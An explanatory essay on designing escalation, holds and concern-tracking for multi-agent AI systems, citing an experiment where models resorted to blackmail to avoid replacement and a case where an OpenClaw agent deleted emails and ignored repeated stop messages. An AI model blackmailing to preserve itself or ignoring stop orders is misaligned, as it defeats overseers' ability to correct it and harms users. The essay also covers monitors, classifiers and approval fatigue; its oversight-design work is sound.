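On the night of the migration, the escalation ladder would end at 02:21. At 02:35 the orchestrator, which would still have a final report to deliver at 03:00, would ask the scheduler to release job 71. The hold would stay because the request would not name who made the decision or give a reason for it. At 02:40 the scheduler would skip the job and record why.

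### When stopping does harm

Some jobs are dangerous to stop halfway. Suppose the migration includes a step that moves customers' logins from the old system to the new one. If a hold takes effect partway through, some customers will be writing to the old database and others to the new one, and somebody will have to merge the two by hand. The safe checkpoints are before and after the step. If a concern arrives during the step, the subagent should either finish or reverse it, and the operator should decide which beforehand.

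Other jobs do harm if they don't run at all. Suppose a subagent reports that the script for replacing a leaked password may lock some customers out for an hour, at a cost of $5,000. Holding the script until morning would leave the old password in place, at an expected cost of $50,000. The hold costs 10 times as much as the lockout, so the default is to carry on, even if the concern is certain to be right. Because the script will run even if nobody replies, this is where the operator should spend money on the second channel and the full ladder.

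Another reason to settle these cases in advance is that a subagent misled by planted instructions could otherwise keep the leaked password in use by raising a false alarm about its replacement.

A hold can also become more harmful the longer it lasts. Pausing the copying might be harmless at 02:30 but disruptive at 06:00, when customers start to log in. Similarly, Toyota's stocks between segments keep a local stop from spreading for only about ten minutes. The plan for each job should therefore state how long a hold can last before it does significant harm, and the responders should get a new page shortly before that time is up.

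### Concerns too small for a hold

Toyota doesn't stop its lines for every defect. The guide on Lean Blog's 2012 visit explained that leaders may have to choose between stopping and losing $1 million now, or carrying on and losing $10 million later. Workers can correct some faults at the end of the line, such as one in a steering wheel, but by then they can't reach a wiring harness deep inside the car. A reader who had learned the system from former Toyota managers added that a team may sometimes pass a fault on, but only if the next team has agreed to take it.

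The same test works for agents, because what matters is whether the next steps will make the problem harder to fix. If a copying subagent notices that one column stores dates in an unusual format, someone can convert them next week, so the concern needs an owner and a later deadline, perhaps the end of the next working day. Copying can continue without a reply in the meantime. If job 71 were about to delete the only record of the original dates, the same finding would justify a hold.

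An agent trying to finish its task is badly placed to judge how serious its own findings are, so concerns should be graded by the job involved. A program can put a hold on any irreversible job mentioned in a concern, and neither the subagent nor the orchestrator should be able to reclassify the concern as minor. This will produce some unnecessary holds, for instance when a subagent mentions job 71 only in passing, but the company can afford a few at $500 each.

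### Whether a guaranteed pause changes what agents do

Miller argues that the delayed stop makes workers less reluctant to pull the cord, because a call about a small problem usually doesn't stop the line. Something similar may be true of AI agents. In 2025 Gomez tested, for the small AI safety organisation Wiser Human, whether a safe way to report a problem would keep agents from taking harmful actions. The idea came from how companies manage employees who might misuse their access. These companies don't assume perfect behaviour, and they give people under pressure a legitimate way to raise problems, such as a grievance procedure.

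Gomez collected 66,600 samples in an experiment using a scenario developed by Anthropic, in which a model with access to a company's email learns that an executive intends to replace it and is having an affair. Without any countermeasure, ten models from different developers resorted to blackmail in an average of 38.73% of cases. Gomez then offered them alternatives, including an escalation channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. With the best-performing countermeasure, the rate fell to 0.85%, and the main results held for all ten models without retraining. She also tested compliance notices, so the 0.85% shouldn't be attributed to the escalation channel alone.

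A fall from about 387 cases in 1,000 to 8 or 9 is large, but blackmail is very different from a failed restore. Wiser Human calls the scenario simplified. The models were under threat, whereas the backup subagent has nothing to gain from keeping quiet and might do so simply because nobody asked. The models had also been promised a review. The experiment didn't test whether they would keep using the channel after several reports went unanswered, which is the more likely problem for an operator whose ladder fails 5.8% of the time. The blackmail rate also doesn't show how often a model would use such a channel unnecessarily, which matters when each use can hold up a job.

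The result supports one easy precaution, which is for the orchestrator to tell the backup subagent in its task message that raising a concern about an irreversible job puts the job on hold until somebody with authority has decided. The statement has to be true. The operator can check whether it makes a difference by planting a broken backup in test runs with and without the statement and counting how often the subagent reports the problem. Wiser Human has released its code, so others can repeat the original experiment with newer models.

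## Providing enough people to answer

The response deadline of 02:20 protects the old tables only if somebody is free to take up the concern before then. An operator with 40 agents could set a sensible deadline for every concern and still miss many of the deadlines because the people who should answer are busy with earlier concerns or their own work.

### A leader with no car to build

At Toyota, one team leader supports four to six workers and has no production job. The leader reaches a worker within eight seconds of the worker pulling the andon cord, according to Lean Blog's *The Most Misunderstood Role in the Toyota Production System* (2026), which reports a talk by Jamie Bonini of Toyota's support centre for outside organisations. The Lean Enterprise Institute's *Team Leader* gives a slightly higher count of five to eight workers, and Lean Blog noted roughly eight on its 2012 plant visit.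 Bonini said that finance departments elsewhere tend to see the role as 25% overhead.

The Toyota veteran Takehiko Harada warned against giving the leader routine production work whenever no lamp is lit. According to Lean Blog's summary of his book, a worker who calls for help then has to wait, the process falls further behind, and one unresolved problem creates another. In quiet periods the leader should look for the causes of earlier calls. Harada's warning also applies to an engineer who reviews agents' concerns between pieces of her own coding, and to an orchestrator that reads its messages only between other steps.

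When nobody has time to respond, people stop using the signal. According to the BBC report, there were about 2,000 pulls a week at Toyota's Kentucky plant and about two at a Ford truck plant. It is very unlikely that Ford's workers had a thousand times fewer problems. With AI agents, the operator may be the one who gives up and mutes reports that nobody has time to read.

The considerations behind Toyota's ratio are more useful here than the ratio itself, which doesn't carry over directly because an assembly worker repeats a job of about a minute and an agent may work for hours. The Lean Enterprise Institute's *Team Leaders*, an article that Claude wrote from a webinar transcript, lists how quickly the leader can reach the problem, how many problems arise and how complex they are, and how skilled the workers and the leader are. For someone reviewing agents, reaching the problem mostly means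 reading enough of the log to understand it.

### How many reviewers 40 agents need

Suppose each of the 40 agents raises one concern every two hours, and a reviewer needs six minutes to answer one. That makes 20 concerns and 120 minutes of work an hour, exactly enough to fill two reviewers' time. With only two reviewers, the queue would still tend to keep growing, because they lose time whenever they have nothing to do and have no extra time to clear the backlog from busy spells.

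The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out how long callers wait for a free line at a telephone exchange, and call centres still use his formula, known as Erlang C. It starts from the load *a*, the number of reviewers the work would keep busy on average, which here is 2. With *n* reviewers, the chance that a new concern finds all of them busy is:

**C = B ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ⁻¹/(n−1)! + B), where B = (aⁿ/n!) × n/(n − a)**

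The chance of waiting longer than a set time *t*, when each answer takes *h* on average, is:

**C × e^(−(n − a) × t/h)**

For three reviewers, B is 8/6 × 3 = 4 and the other terms add up to 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, so C is 4/9, or 44%. Multiplying by e^(−5/6), which is 0.43, gives a 19% chance of waiting more than five minutes.

| Reviewers | Share of time busy | Concerns that wait at all | Wait over 5 minutes | Wait over 20 minutes |
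|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | The queue keeps growing | | |
| 3 | 67% | 44% | 19% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 50% | 17% | 3.3% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 40% | 6% | 0.5% | Almost none |

Adding the fourth reviewer cuts the number of waits over five minutes to about a sixth. It also leaves each reviewer idle half the time, which looks wasteful on a staffing plan, as Toyota's team leaders do. Whether the fourth reviewer is worth adding depends on the deadlines. If every concern allowed 20 minutes, as in the migration, three reviewers would be enough.

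The reviewers should also share one queue, so that when one is busy another can take the next concern. A lone reviewer with ten agents would keep 33% of concerns waiting over five minutes, ten times the share for four reviewers with 40 agents, although the ratio is the same. A company that assigns each engineer her own agents therefore needs more engineers, although each will know her agents' work better and may answer faster.

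### When concerns arrive together

Erlang's formula holds only if concerns arrive independently and at a steady average rate. Agents that run on the same model and use the same systems can break both conditions. If a storage server fails and all 40 agents report it at once, four reviewers need an hour to handle the reports. The average wait is 27 minutes, and 36 of the 40 reports wait more than five minutes, whereas the formula predicts that only one or two would.

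Merging reports that name the same fault and the same threatened job, as described for repeated calls, reduces this hour of work to one six-minute answer. The merged entry should keep the earliest deadline among the reports, because one agent may have only ten minutes before a deletion while the others have until morning.

Copies of one model can misread the same log line in the same way, so 40 matching reports should not be treated as 40 independent confirmations. The count shows how far a fault has spread, but a reviewer still has to look at the evidence.

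Merging doesn't help when the concerns are different. After a faulty software update, 40 agents could report 40 separate breakages within minutes. The operator then needs people it can call in, and a way to hold irreversible jobs until those people arrive.

### Answers that come too quickly

A reviewer can also shorten the queue by answering concerns without reading them. If each answer took one minute instead of six, a single reviewer could serve all 40 agents, and only about 1% of concerns would wait over five minutes. Response times are therefore shortest when a reviewer approves everything unread, and recent evidence suggests that reviewers often do this.

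Much of that evidence is about permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts in Claude Code. That figure is weak evidence on its own, because most of the requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore also had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and swapped one prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

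The testers were working in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose, so developers may do better with their own data. Anthropic also published the study to support a change to its product. But independent surveys point the same way:

- Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. Careful readers of the agents' code were hardly better, at 61%.
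- Of the 115 practitioners surveyed by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully. Another 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default, and a respondent could choose more than one answer.

Both surveys record what people say they do, which is probably more flattering than what they do.

Warning reviewers about the danger may not be enough. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of one. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier users could both hear of more incidents and approve more. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were more careful with several kinds of action, including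 destructive commands, perhaps because they had something concrete to check.

Approval prompts often lack concrete detail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave the command but not its effect on the files. A reviewer can't judge "run job 71" unless the prompt also says that the job deletes the only working copy. Such detail seems to affect users' decisions. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests.

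Letting people write their own rules in advance doesn't remove the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions, some of which went beyond what the agent should have done. When prompted about one of these overreaching actions, participants who judged every action approved it 40% of the time, and those who had set rules beforehand approved it 67% of the time. The second group's rules determined which actions they were prompted about, so the difference doesn't show that writing rules makes people careless.

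### Questions in the same queue

Agents also stop to ask ordinary questions, which take up reviewers' time. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, Claude paused to ask in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to a blog post by the software vendor Cosmic. Claude was offering a choice between approaches in 35% of its pauses and seeking approval for an action in 11%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

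Suppose each of the 40 agents completes two such complex turns an hour. If 16.4% of those turns produce a question, the agents add about 13 questions an hour to the 20 concerns. If each question also takes six minutes, then with four reviewers the share of concerns that wait over five minutes rises from 3.3% to more than a third. Most of these questions can wait, since the agent will normally do nothing until it hears back. They belong in a separate queue, or at least behind any concern about an irreversible job.

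### Supervising AI chats at Alibaba

The best field evidence on people stepping in for an AI agent comes from customer service. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a test that Alibaba ran in August 2024 with 647 randomly chosen workers on its shopping site, Taobao. For 17 days, 302 of them supervised an agent that handled standard enquiries, and answered all other chats themselves. The other 345 answered every chat without the agent. The data cover 680,676 chats, about 6% of which were standard enquiries that the agent could take.

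A monitoring program called the worker when a customer's problem was beyond the agent's abilities or when the customer grew frustrated. Workers could also step in without being called. A person took over 65% of the 11,069 chats the agent started. The table compares each kind with similar chats that people handled from the start. The duration percentages are converted from the paper's logarithmic coefficients.

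| What happened | Chats | Duration | Rating (1 to 5) | Customers who came back within a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program called: problem beyond the agent | 4,879 | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Program called: customer frustrated | 954 | 50% longer | 0.93 lower | 6 points more |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 1,362 | 10% longer | 0.52 lower | 3 points fewer, on weak evidence |
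| Agent finished alone | 3,874 | 48% shorter | 0.86 lower | No clear change |

Frustrated customers reached a person late in the chat. Workers then sent fewer messages than after the other calls (8.9 on average, compared with about 10) and showed less initiative in finding a solution. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put in less effort when a chat already seems unlikely to succeed.

Their comparison by type of call is weaker evidence than the experiment as a whole. Alibaba randomised which workers supervised the agent, but it couldn't randomise which customers became angry. The researchers matched chats on twelve characteristics but couldn't match them on anger that developed during the chat, so part of the 0.93 gap would probably have appeared regardless of who answered. The drop of 0.41 points across all standard enquiries is more reliable because it rests on the random assignment.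 However, only 17% of chats received a rating, and the agent dates from 2024.

These workers had the divided job that Harada warned against, handling about three chats at once. Even so, ratings for the chats they answered themselves rose by 0.09 points, apparently because the agent had taken some of their load and they switched away from those chats less often. Over all chats, duration fell by about 3% and ratings did not change significantly. Wang and colleagues conclude that neither specialised supervisors nor a mixed role is better in every respect. The case for a responder with no other work is much stronger for concerns about irreversible jobs, where a late answer can mean losing a database, than for a shop's enquiries.

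### Shortening the queue

An operator with 40 agents and three reviewers has several ways to reduce the share of concerns that wait too long, now 19%. The same formula gives a rough estimate of each one's effect.

| Change | Concerns that wait over 5 minutes |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| Add a fourth reviewer | 3.3% |
| Run 30 agents instead of 40 | 6.8% |
| Answer urgent concerns first, if one in five is urgent | 5% of the urgent ones |
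| Let an AI agent settle the easier half | About 10% of the rest |

Adding a reviewer works best but costs the most, especially at night. Running fewer agents reduces the number of concerns but delays the work. An operator can also reduce concerns by removing their causes, as Toyota's leaders do in quiet periods. If half the concerns come from one badly written task message, rewriting it is cheaper than hiring a reviewer.

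Sorting concerns by urgency barely delays the less urgent ones, which wait about three minutes on average, up from 2.7. The sorting program should rank concerns by the threatened job and its deadline, for the reasons given earlier about agents grading their own findings. Sorting doesn't increase the number of concerns reviewers can handle, so if there is more work than they can do, the concerns at the bottom may never get an answer. The operator should therefore watch the age of the oldest unanswered concern.

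An AI agent that helps answer concerns saves people less time than you might expect from the number it handles, because it handles the easy ones. If the easier half of concerns take three minutes each and the harder half take nine, an agent that handles the easier half removes only a quarter of the work.

### An AI agent as first responder

The argument for an AI first responder is that it is always available and doesn't get bored. In Anthropic's study, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while human testers blocked 13.6%. The classifier's rate didn't fall as sessions grew longer. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety monitoring had flagged, 6.3% of those in which people approved actions by hand contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, however, so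 the two sets of sessions may have differed in other ways.

Suppose subagents raise 160 concerns in a night, eight of them serious. Reviewers who caught 13.6% of the serious ones would find about one, and an AI responder that caught 89% would find about seven. Nobody has shown that these rates carry over to concerns. A classifier checking a command can see the dangerous thing itself, whereas a concern like the backup subagent's depends on what another agent will do later and on what the engineer may already know.

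The AI responder also has to hand its findings to a person. Little is gained if it passes seven serious concerns to a tired engineer who releases the holds by reflex. She should see those seven separately from the routine requests, along with the consequence of releasing each hold.

An AI responder may still share the orchestrator's misreadings if both run on the same model, and it may wait too long to pass a problem to a person, as the Alibaba program did with frustrated customers. Auto mode's classifier, though good, missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Auto mode falls back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and an AI responder for concerns needs a similar point at which it must bring in a person.

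The AI responder could reasonably merge duplicates, confirm that the hold is in place, gather the logs and settle concerns about work that is easy to undo. It could pass any concern about an irreversible job to a person, but could not dismiss it. This would keep most of the benefit of using an AI responder, since a reviewer spends much of the six minutes finding out what happened.

### A concern that never leaves the agents

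Adding AI responders creates a new way to lose a concern, because agents can pass it in a circle without resolving it. Suppose the engineer had set up a triage agent and a database agent for the migration. At 02:02 the orchestrator sends the concern to the triage agent, which assigns it to the database agent at 02:04 because it contains the word "backup". The database agent finds that the deletion is on the orchestrator's schedule and returns the concern to the orchestrator at 02:06. The orchestrator sends it back to the triage agent at 02:08.

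These three agents are all working, unlike agents that wait for each other, and each makes a defensible choice. If nothing stops them, by the time the deletion starts at 02:40 they will have passed the concern on 19 times after the first handover. The operator's dashboard will look excellent because no agent will have taken more than two minutes to respond, and a time limit that restarts at every handover will never expire.

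The time limit therefore has to belong to the concern, so that the deadline stays at 02:20 whoever holds it. The tracking program should also allow only two handovers between agents, after which the next must go to a person. In this case, the database agent's attempt to return the concern at 02:06 would be the third handover, so the program would instead page the engineer with a list of the agents that had already passed it on.

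## Keeping a record that outlives the agents

To stop agents from passing a concern in a circle, the tracking program needs a record of who has already handled it and when it is due. The program has to store the concern and this record outside the agents' contexts, because anything kept only there can be lost. A subagent's context disappears when the subagent finishes, and an orchestrator may crash and restart with an empty one. In a long session, compaction also replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary to make room.

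### An instruction that vanished

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on alignment in Meta's superintelligence team, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her real inbox. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The agent started deleting emails anyway. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," Yue wrote in a post quoted on developer Simon Willison's blog.

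At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02 and typed "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Goldman (2026) reports that Yue had to run to the Mac mini that hosted the agent to stop it.

Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. The diagnosis of the cause is Yue's own. She had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files but thought she might have missed one. If the stop messages arrived after compaction, compaction doesn't explain why the agent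 ignored them.

Still, the case shows two risks of relying on an agent to remember a warning. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, and Yue blamed the size of the real one for the compaction, so an operator who rehearses the migration with a ten-minute job may never see this failure. The agent could also delete emails the whole time, and the only safeguard was a sentence in its conversation. A block in the mail software would have survived the compaction.

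Nobody seems to have published a rate for how often compaction drops a concern, but even a small rate would add up. If each compaction had a 2% chance (an invented figure) of dropping a particular concern, an orchestrator that went through ten in one night would lose it 18% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰). An orchestrator that rereads the list of open concerns after every compaction would get the concern back.

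### Messages that stay open

Air traffic controllers and pilots already exchange written messages that stay open until somebody closes them. The system is controller-pilot data link, which sends text between the control centre and the cockpit. In ICAO's *Global Operational Data Link (GOLD) Manual*, a message is open if the sender's system is still waiting for a required reply. Each kind of message has its own set of valid replies, which FAA's *Chapter 14. Data Link Communications* lists by code:

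| Code | Typical message to the crew | Replies that close it |
|---|---|---|
| W/U | An instruction, such as a climb | "Wilco" or "unable" |
| A/N | A yes-or-no question | "Affirm" or "negative" |
| R | Information, such as a route to expect later | "Roger" |
| Y | A request for a report | A message with the answer |
| N or NE | A message that needs no formal reply | None, because it counts as closed from the start |

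An error message also closes the first three kinds, but "standby" closes none of them. It means that somebody is considering the message, and some control centres send it automatically when a pilot's request arrives. An orchestrator's "noted" is much the same. A controller who sends "standby" must still answer the crew within a reasonable time.

The GOLD manual follows one request through the system. The aircraft and the ground system each number their own messages, and each reply carries the number of the message it answers.

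| Message | Number | Answers | What is open afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew asks for flight level 350 | 8 | | The request |
| Controller: "standby" | 12 | 8 | The request |
| Controller: climb to 350 and report maintaining it | 13 | 8 | The instruction |
| Crew: "wilco" | 9 | 13 | Nothing, as far as the software is concerned |
| Crew: maintaining 350 | 10 | | Nothing |

The manual calls an exchange that ends in "wilco" technically closed but operationally open, because the controller doesn't yet know that the aircraft has reached its new level. Similarly, when an agent promises to pause job 71, the concern stays operationally open until someone checks the job's status in the scheduler.

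The timers depend on the system. In European airspace, the pilot has 100 seconds to answer, and sending "standby" starts another 100 seconds. A pilot who sends it after 20 seconds has 120 in total, and one who waits until the 99th second has 199. An agent that could extend its deadline this way would also gain by asking late, so any extension to a concern's deadline should be counted from the old deadline and should never pass the point of no return.

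If the pilot's timer runs out, the aircraft returns an error and both systems close the message unanswered. The older system, used mainly over oceans, has no automatic timeout on the ground, so a crew's request can stay open indefinitely. Neither arrangement would suit a subagent's concern, because the first would let it lapse and the second could leave it waiting forever.

Aviation copes because the controller's duty doesn't end when the software closes the message. If no proper answer to a clearance arrives, the controller has to keep protecting the airspace and sort out the matter by voice, because the crew may have received the clearance and already be climbing. Similarly, a hold on job 71 should stay in place until somebody has settled the concern, whatever the status of the messages about it.

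The whole exchange can have a time limit too. The manual's earlier edition, *Global Operational Data Link Document (GOLD)* (2013), describes a performance standard for routes where aircraft may be only 30 nautical miles apart. The standard allows four minutes from when the controller starts a message to when the crew's answer arrives. EUROCONTROL's *ATC Data Link Operational Guidance in support of DLS Regulation No 29/2009* leaves time-critical situations to voice rather than data link. An operator should likewise keep concerns in the record and use the phone to wake people.

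Some aircraft also reject messages that arrive too late. As Code7700 explains, the crew's system replies that the network delayed the message and asks the controller to resend it or call. Approvals for agents need a similar check. If the engineer agrees at 02:10 to let job 71 run but the scheduler doesn't receive her answer until 06:00, it should ask her again, because the facts may have changed.

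On the older data link system, most emergency messages from a crew have the code for "no reply needed", so the software doesn't track whether anybody answered. The FAA tells controllers to use other means to let the crew know that the message arrived. A record for agents should therefore keep every concern open by default, however the subagent labels it.

### Alarms that stop by themselves

Refineries and chemical plants separate acknowledging a problem from solving it, as cockpits do, but they also account for problems that go away before anybody looks. Their main alarm standard is ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation (ISA). According to ISA, the International Electrotechnical Commission has adopted the standard, and the 2016 edition strengthened the requirements for what a control system must be able to do.

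The standard tracks the state of the process and the operator's response separately:

| | Operator hasn't acknowledged | Operator has acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| **Process outside its limits** | Unacknowledged alarm | Acknowledged alarm |
| **Process back within its limits** | Returned to normal, unacknowledged | Normal |

Suppose a tank overheats at 02:00 while the operator is away and cools down by 02:10. A plain warning light would go out, and the operator would never know. An alarm in the state "returned to normal, unacknowledged" stays on the list until the operator acknowledges it. If the tank overheats again before then, the alarm becomes active again, according to the documentation of PyAutomation, an alarm program.

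A backup can behave like this tank. If the restore test fails at 02:00 and passes at 02:10, a program might close the concern because of the second result. But a backup that restores only sometimes isn't reliable enough to justify deleting the old tables, so somebody has to look at both results and decide whether to close the concern.

OPC Foundation's *4.8 Alarms*, part of a standard for exchanging data between industrial systems, has a stricter option for such cases. A "latched" alarm stays active until somebody resets it, even if the reading returns to normal. The standard suggests latching for alarms that need a physical inspection. Every concern about an irreversible job should be latched.

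Operators also need a way to silence alarms, because one fault can set off hundreds. An operator can temporarily silence, or "shelve", an alarm, for example during maintenance. The system can also suppress less important alarms when many go off at once so that the operator sees the critical ones, as the OPC Foundation explains. Shelved and suppressed alarms keep working in the background, but the system stops processing a disabled alarm. Control systems commonly limit how long an operator can shelve an alarm, so that it returns even if the operator forgets.

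Muting a concern should stop only the pages. The hold stays in place, the deadline keeps running, and the mute expires automatically before the deadline. Agents shouldn't be able to mute anything, and nobody should be able to disable an open concern.

Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) lists the usual reasons an industrial alarm stays active for more than 24 hours: the corrective action didn't work, the equipment is broken, or the right limit depends on how the plant is running. A concern that has been open for days probably has a similar cause, such as a decision that nobody could carry out. The operator should review old concerns one at a time, since closing them all to tidy the list would close some that are unresolved.

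### Fields and states

The record can be an ordinary database table with one row per concern and a history of every change. For the migration, the backup subagent's concern would look like this at 02:01:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Number | 112, which the program never uses again |
| Raised by | Backup subagent, 02:01 |
| Finding | The backup won't restore |
| Evidence | A copy of the restore log |
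| Threatened job | 71, with its status as the scheduler reports it |
| Consequence | No way back once job 71 has deleted the old tables |
| Point of no return | 02:40 |
| Owner | Orchestrator |
| Next deadline | 02:06 |
| Urgency | 1 |
| Decision | Empty (will hold the answer, the reason and a name) |
| Check | Empty (will hold the test, its result and who ran it) |

The evidence field should contain a copy of the log, because a link to a file in the subagent's workspace may stop working when the subagent ends.

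A concern then moves through a series of states. The most important choice is who may make each change, because the extra states add nothing if an orchestrator can mark its own answer "checked".

| State | What has happened | Who may cause the change |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | A concern is in the record, with a hold if the job is irreversible | Any agent, person or monitoring program |
| Received | The message has reached the responder | The tracking program only |
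| Understood | The readback matches what the sender meant | The agent that raised it, after the program has compared job numbers and times |
| Owned | The owner has accepted the concern | The owner |
| Decided | The record has an answer, a reason and a name | Somebody with authority over the threatened job |
| Checked | A test has confirmed what the decision relies on | Anybody except the party that decided and the agent whose job is on hold |
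| Closed | The concern has ended | The tracking program, once every field is complete |
| Reopened | The check failed, or new evidence arrived | Anybody |

A concern must have an owner before anyone accepts it, so the tracking program records the responder it is calling as owner from the start. The state "owned" means that this responder has accepted. If the owner then misses the deadline, the state goes back to "understood". A reopened concern goes through the states again with a new deadline and a new hold. If the agent that raised it has ended by then, another agent or a person must compare the readback with the stored evidence.

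Tracking a minor concern, such as one about a date format, through eight states need not take much effort. A program can record the first three within seconds, and when the work at risk is easy to undo, the orchestrator can accept and decide in a single message.

### Four rules and a sweep

The tracking program enforces four rules:

1. Every open concern has one owner and one running deadline.
2. No held action runs while its concern is open.
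3. Silence can only raise urgency.
4. Only a reasoned decision leads to closure.

A concern always has exactly one running deadline, so it can't be lost between steps. The deadline is first the time by which the responder must answer, then the time for a decision, and then the time for a check.

A held job stays held, even after someone decides it can run, until someone has checked the basis for that decision. Suppose the engineer decides that job 71 can run because she made another copy on Tuesday. The program keeps the hold until someone has restored Tuesday's copy, then closes the concern and releases the job. This takes some time, and an operator might prefer to let a senior person waive the check by name. If so, the record should show the waiver.

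If nobody answers, the program can page more people or use a louder channel, but it can't approve the job, mute the concern or close it. This rule excludes the question dialogs that continued by themselves and the data-link timer that closes an unanswered message. If the harm happens anyway, the concern stays open because somebody still has to decide what to do about the lost data.

Mistaken concerns also need a reasoned decision. If the subagent tested the wrong file, someone has to record that and someone else has to test the right one. The kinds of decision can vary, but "no longer relevant" is not enough without an explanation.

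The program can enforce some of this when an agent tries to change a record, by refusing the change. It can't catch a missed deadline that way, because nothing happens when a deadline passes. For that it needs a sweep, a short routine that goes through the whole list at regular intervals:

```
every minute:
    for each concern that is not closed:
        if it has no owner, or its owner has gone, or it has no deadline:
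            deadline = now

        if now >= deadline:
            urgency = urgency + 1
            if state is "owned": state = "understood"
            take the next step in the plan for the threatened job
                (new owner, whom to page, new deadline)
            if the plan has no steps left: repeat the last one

        if the threatened job is irreversible and has no hold:
            place the hold and page the engineer in charge

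    for each concern closed since the last sweep:
        if the decision, reason, name or check is missing:
            reopen it

    write down the time of this sweep
```

The sweep treats a missing owner or deadline as an overdue concern, so a badly filled record gets attention sooner. Its exception for jobs that are more dangerous to hold than to run, such as replacing a leaked password, should be written into the plan for those jobs. If the sweep runs every five minutes, it might not find a deadline missed at 02:18 until 02:23, which would use up most of the operator's eight-minute margin.

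### The migration as a log

The log follows the short plan for a cheap hold: page the engineer, try her once more and wait for morning.

| Time | Event | State | Owner | Next deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Restore test fails | No record yet | | |
| 02:01 | Backup subagent raises concern 112, and the scheduler holds job 71 | Raised | Orchestrator | 02:06 |
| 02:01 | Message reaches the orchestrator | Received | Orchestrator | 02:06 |
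| 02:02 | Readback names job 64, and the program rejects it | Received | Orchestrator | 02:06 |
| 02:04 | Second readback is right; program pages the engineer | Understood | Engineer | 02:09 |
| 02:08 | Engineer accepts | Owned | Engineer | 02:18 |
| 02:18 | No decision; urgency rises to 2, and the program phones her | Understood | Engineer | 02:23 |
| 02:23 | No answer; urgency rises to 3, and the plan waits for morning | Understood | Engineer | 08:00 |
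| 02:35 | Orchestrator asks for the release of job 71; scheduler refuses | Understood | Engineer | 08:00 |
| 02:40 | Scheduler skips job 71 | Understood | Engineer | 08:00 |
| 03:00 | Orchestrator files its final report and ends | Understood | Engineer | 08:00 |
| 08:00 | Urgency rises to 4; program pages the engineer and the head of operations | Understood | Engineer | 08:05 |
| 08:03 | Engineer accepts | Owned | Engineer | 08:30 |
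| 08:20 | Engineer decides: job 71 waits for a backup that restores, because no other copy exists | Decided | Engineer | 12:00 |
| 11:10 | A new subagent restores a fresh backup, and a program compares the row counts | Checked | Engineer | 12:00 |
| 11:11 | Program closes the concern and lifts the hold | Closed | | |

At 02:35 the orchestrator asked to release the job, which looks strange because it had correctly read back the danger half an hour earlier. Suppose its conversation had been compacted at 02:15, and the summary had reduced the concern to "backup issue reported, engineer informed". Releasing the job would seem reasonable to an orchestrator that had only that summary. The scheduler refused because it checks the record, which had not changed.

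When the engineer sat down at 08:03, the backup subagent and the orchestrator were no longer running. She could see the restore log, the consequence and her own missed deadline, and she decided in 17 minutes.

### What "escalate" leaves open

Some proposals for controlling agents include an escalation step. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a policy engine that checks an agent's work at seven points, from forming a plan to writing the audit record. Besides allowing or denying an action, the engine can pause the agent, escalate to a higher authority, narrow the agent's permissions, modify or defer the action, or roll back what has already happened.

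Escalate sends the question to a person, a more authorised agent or an external workflow. The system registers a pending approval, notifies the chosen authority and suspends the agent until the authority answers. The authority can answer with any of the six operations, for example by letting the agent continue with fewer permissions. If nobody answers, the agent does nothing, so the held action is not carried out.

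Tallam's definition of Escalate has no time limit. Its inputs are the agent's current state, the context and the target authority. Pause has an optional timeout, and Defer has a deadline, after which the engine looks at the case again and often pauses or escalates it. A deferred action may therefore end up in an escalation that waits indefinitely. The definition also names only one target, with no backup, so a plan sent to an approver who has left the company could stay suspended until somebody notices.

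Pause has the opposite weakness, because execution resumes when the timeout runs out. An operator who paused a deletion with a 30-minute timeout would then be relying on a later checkpoint to stop it.

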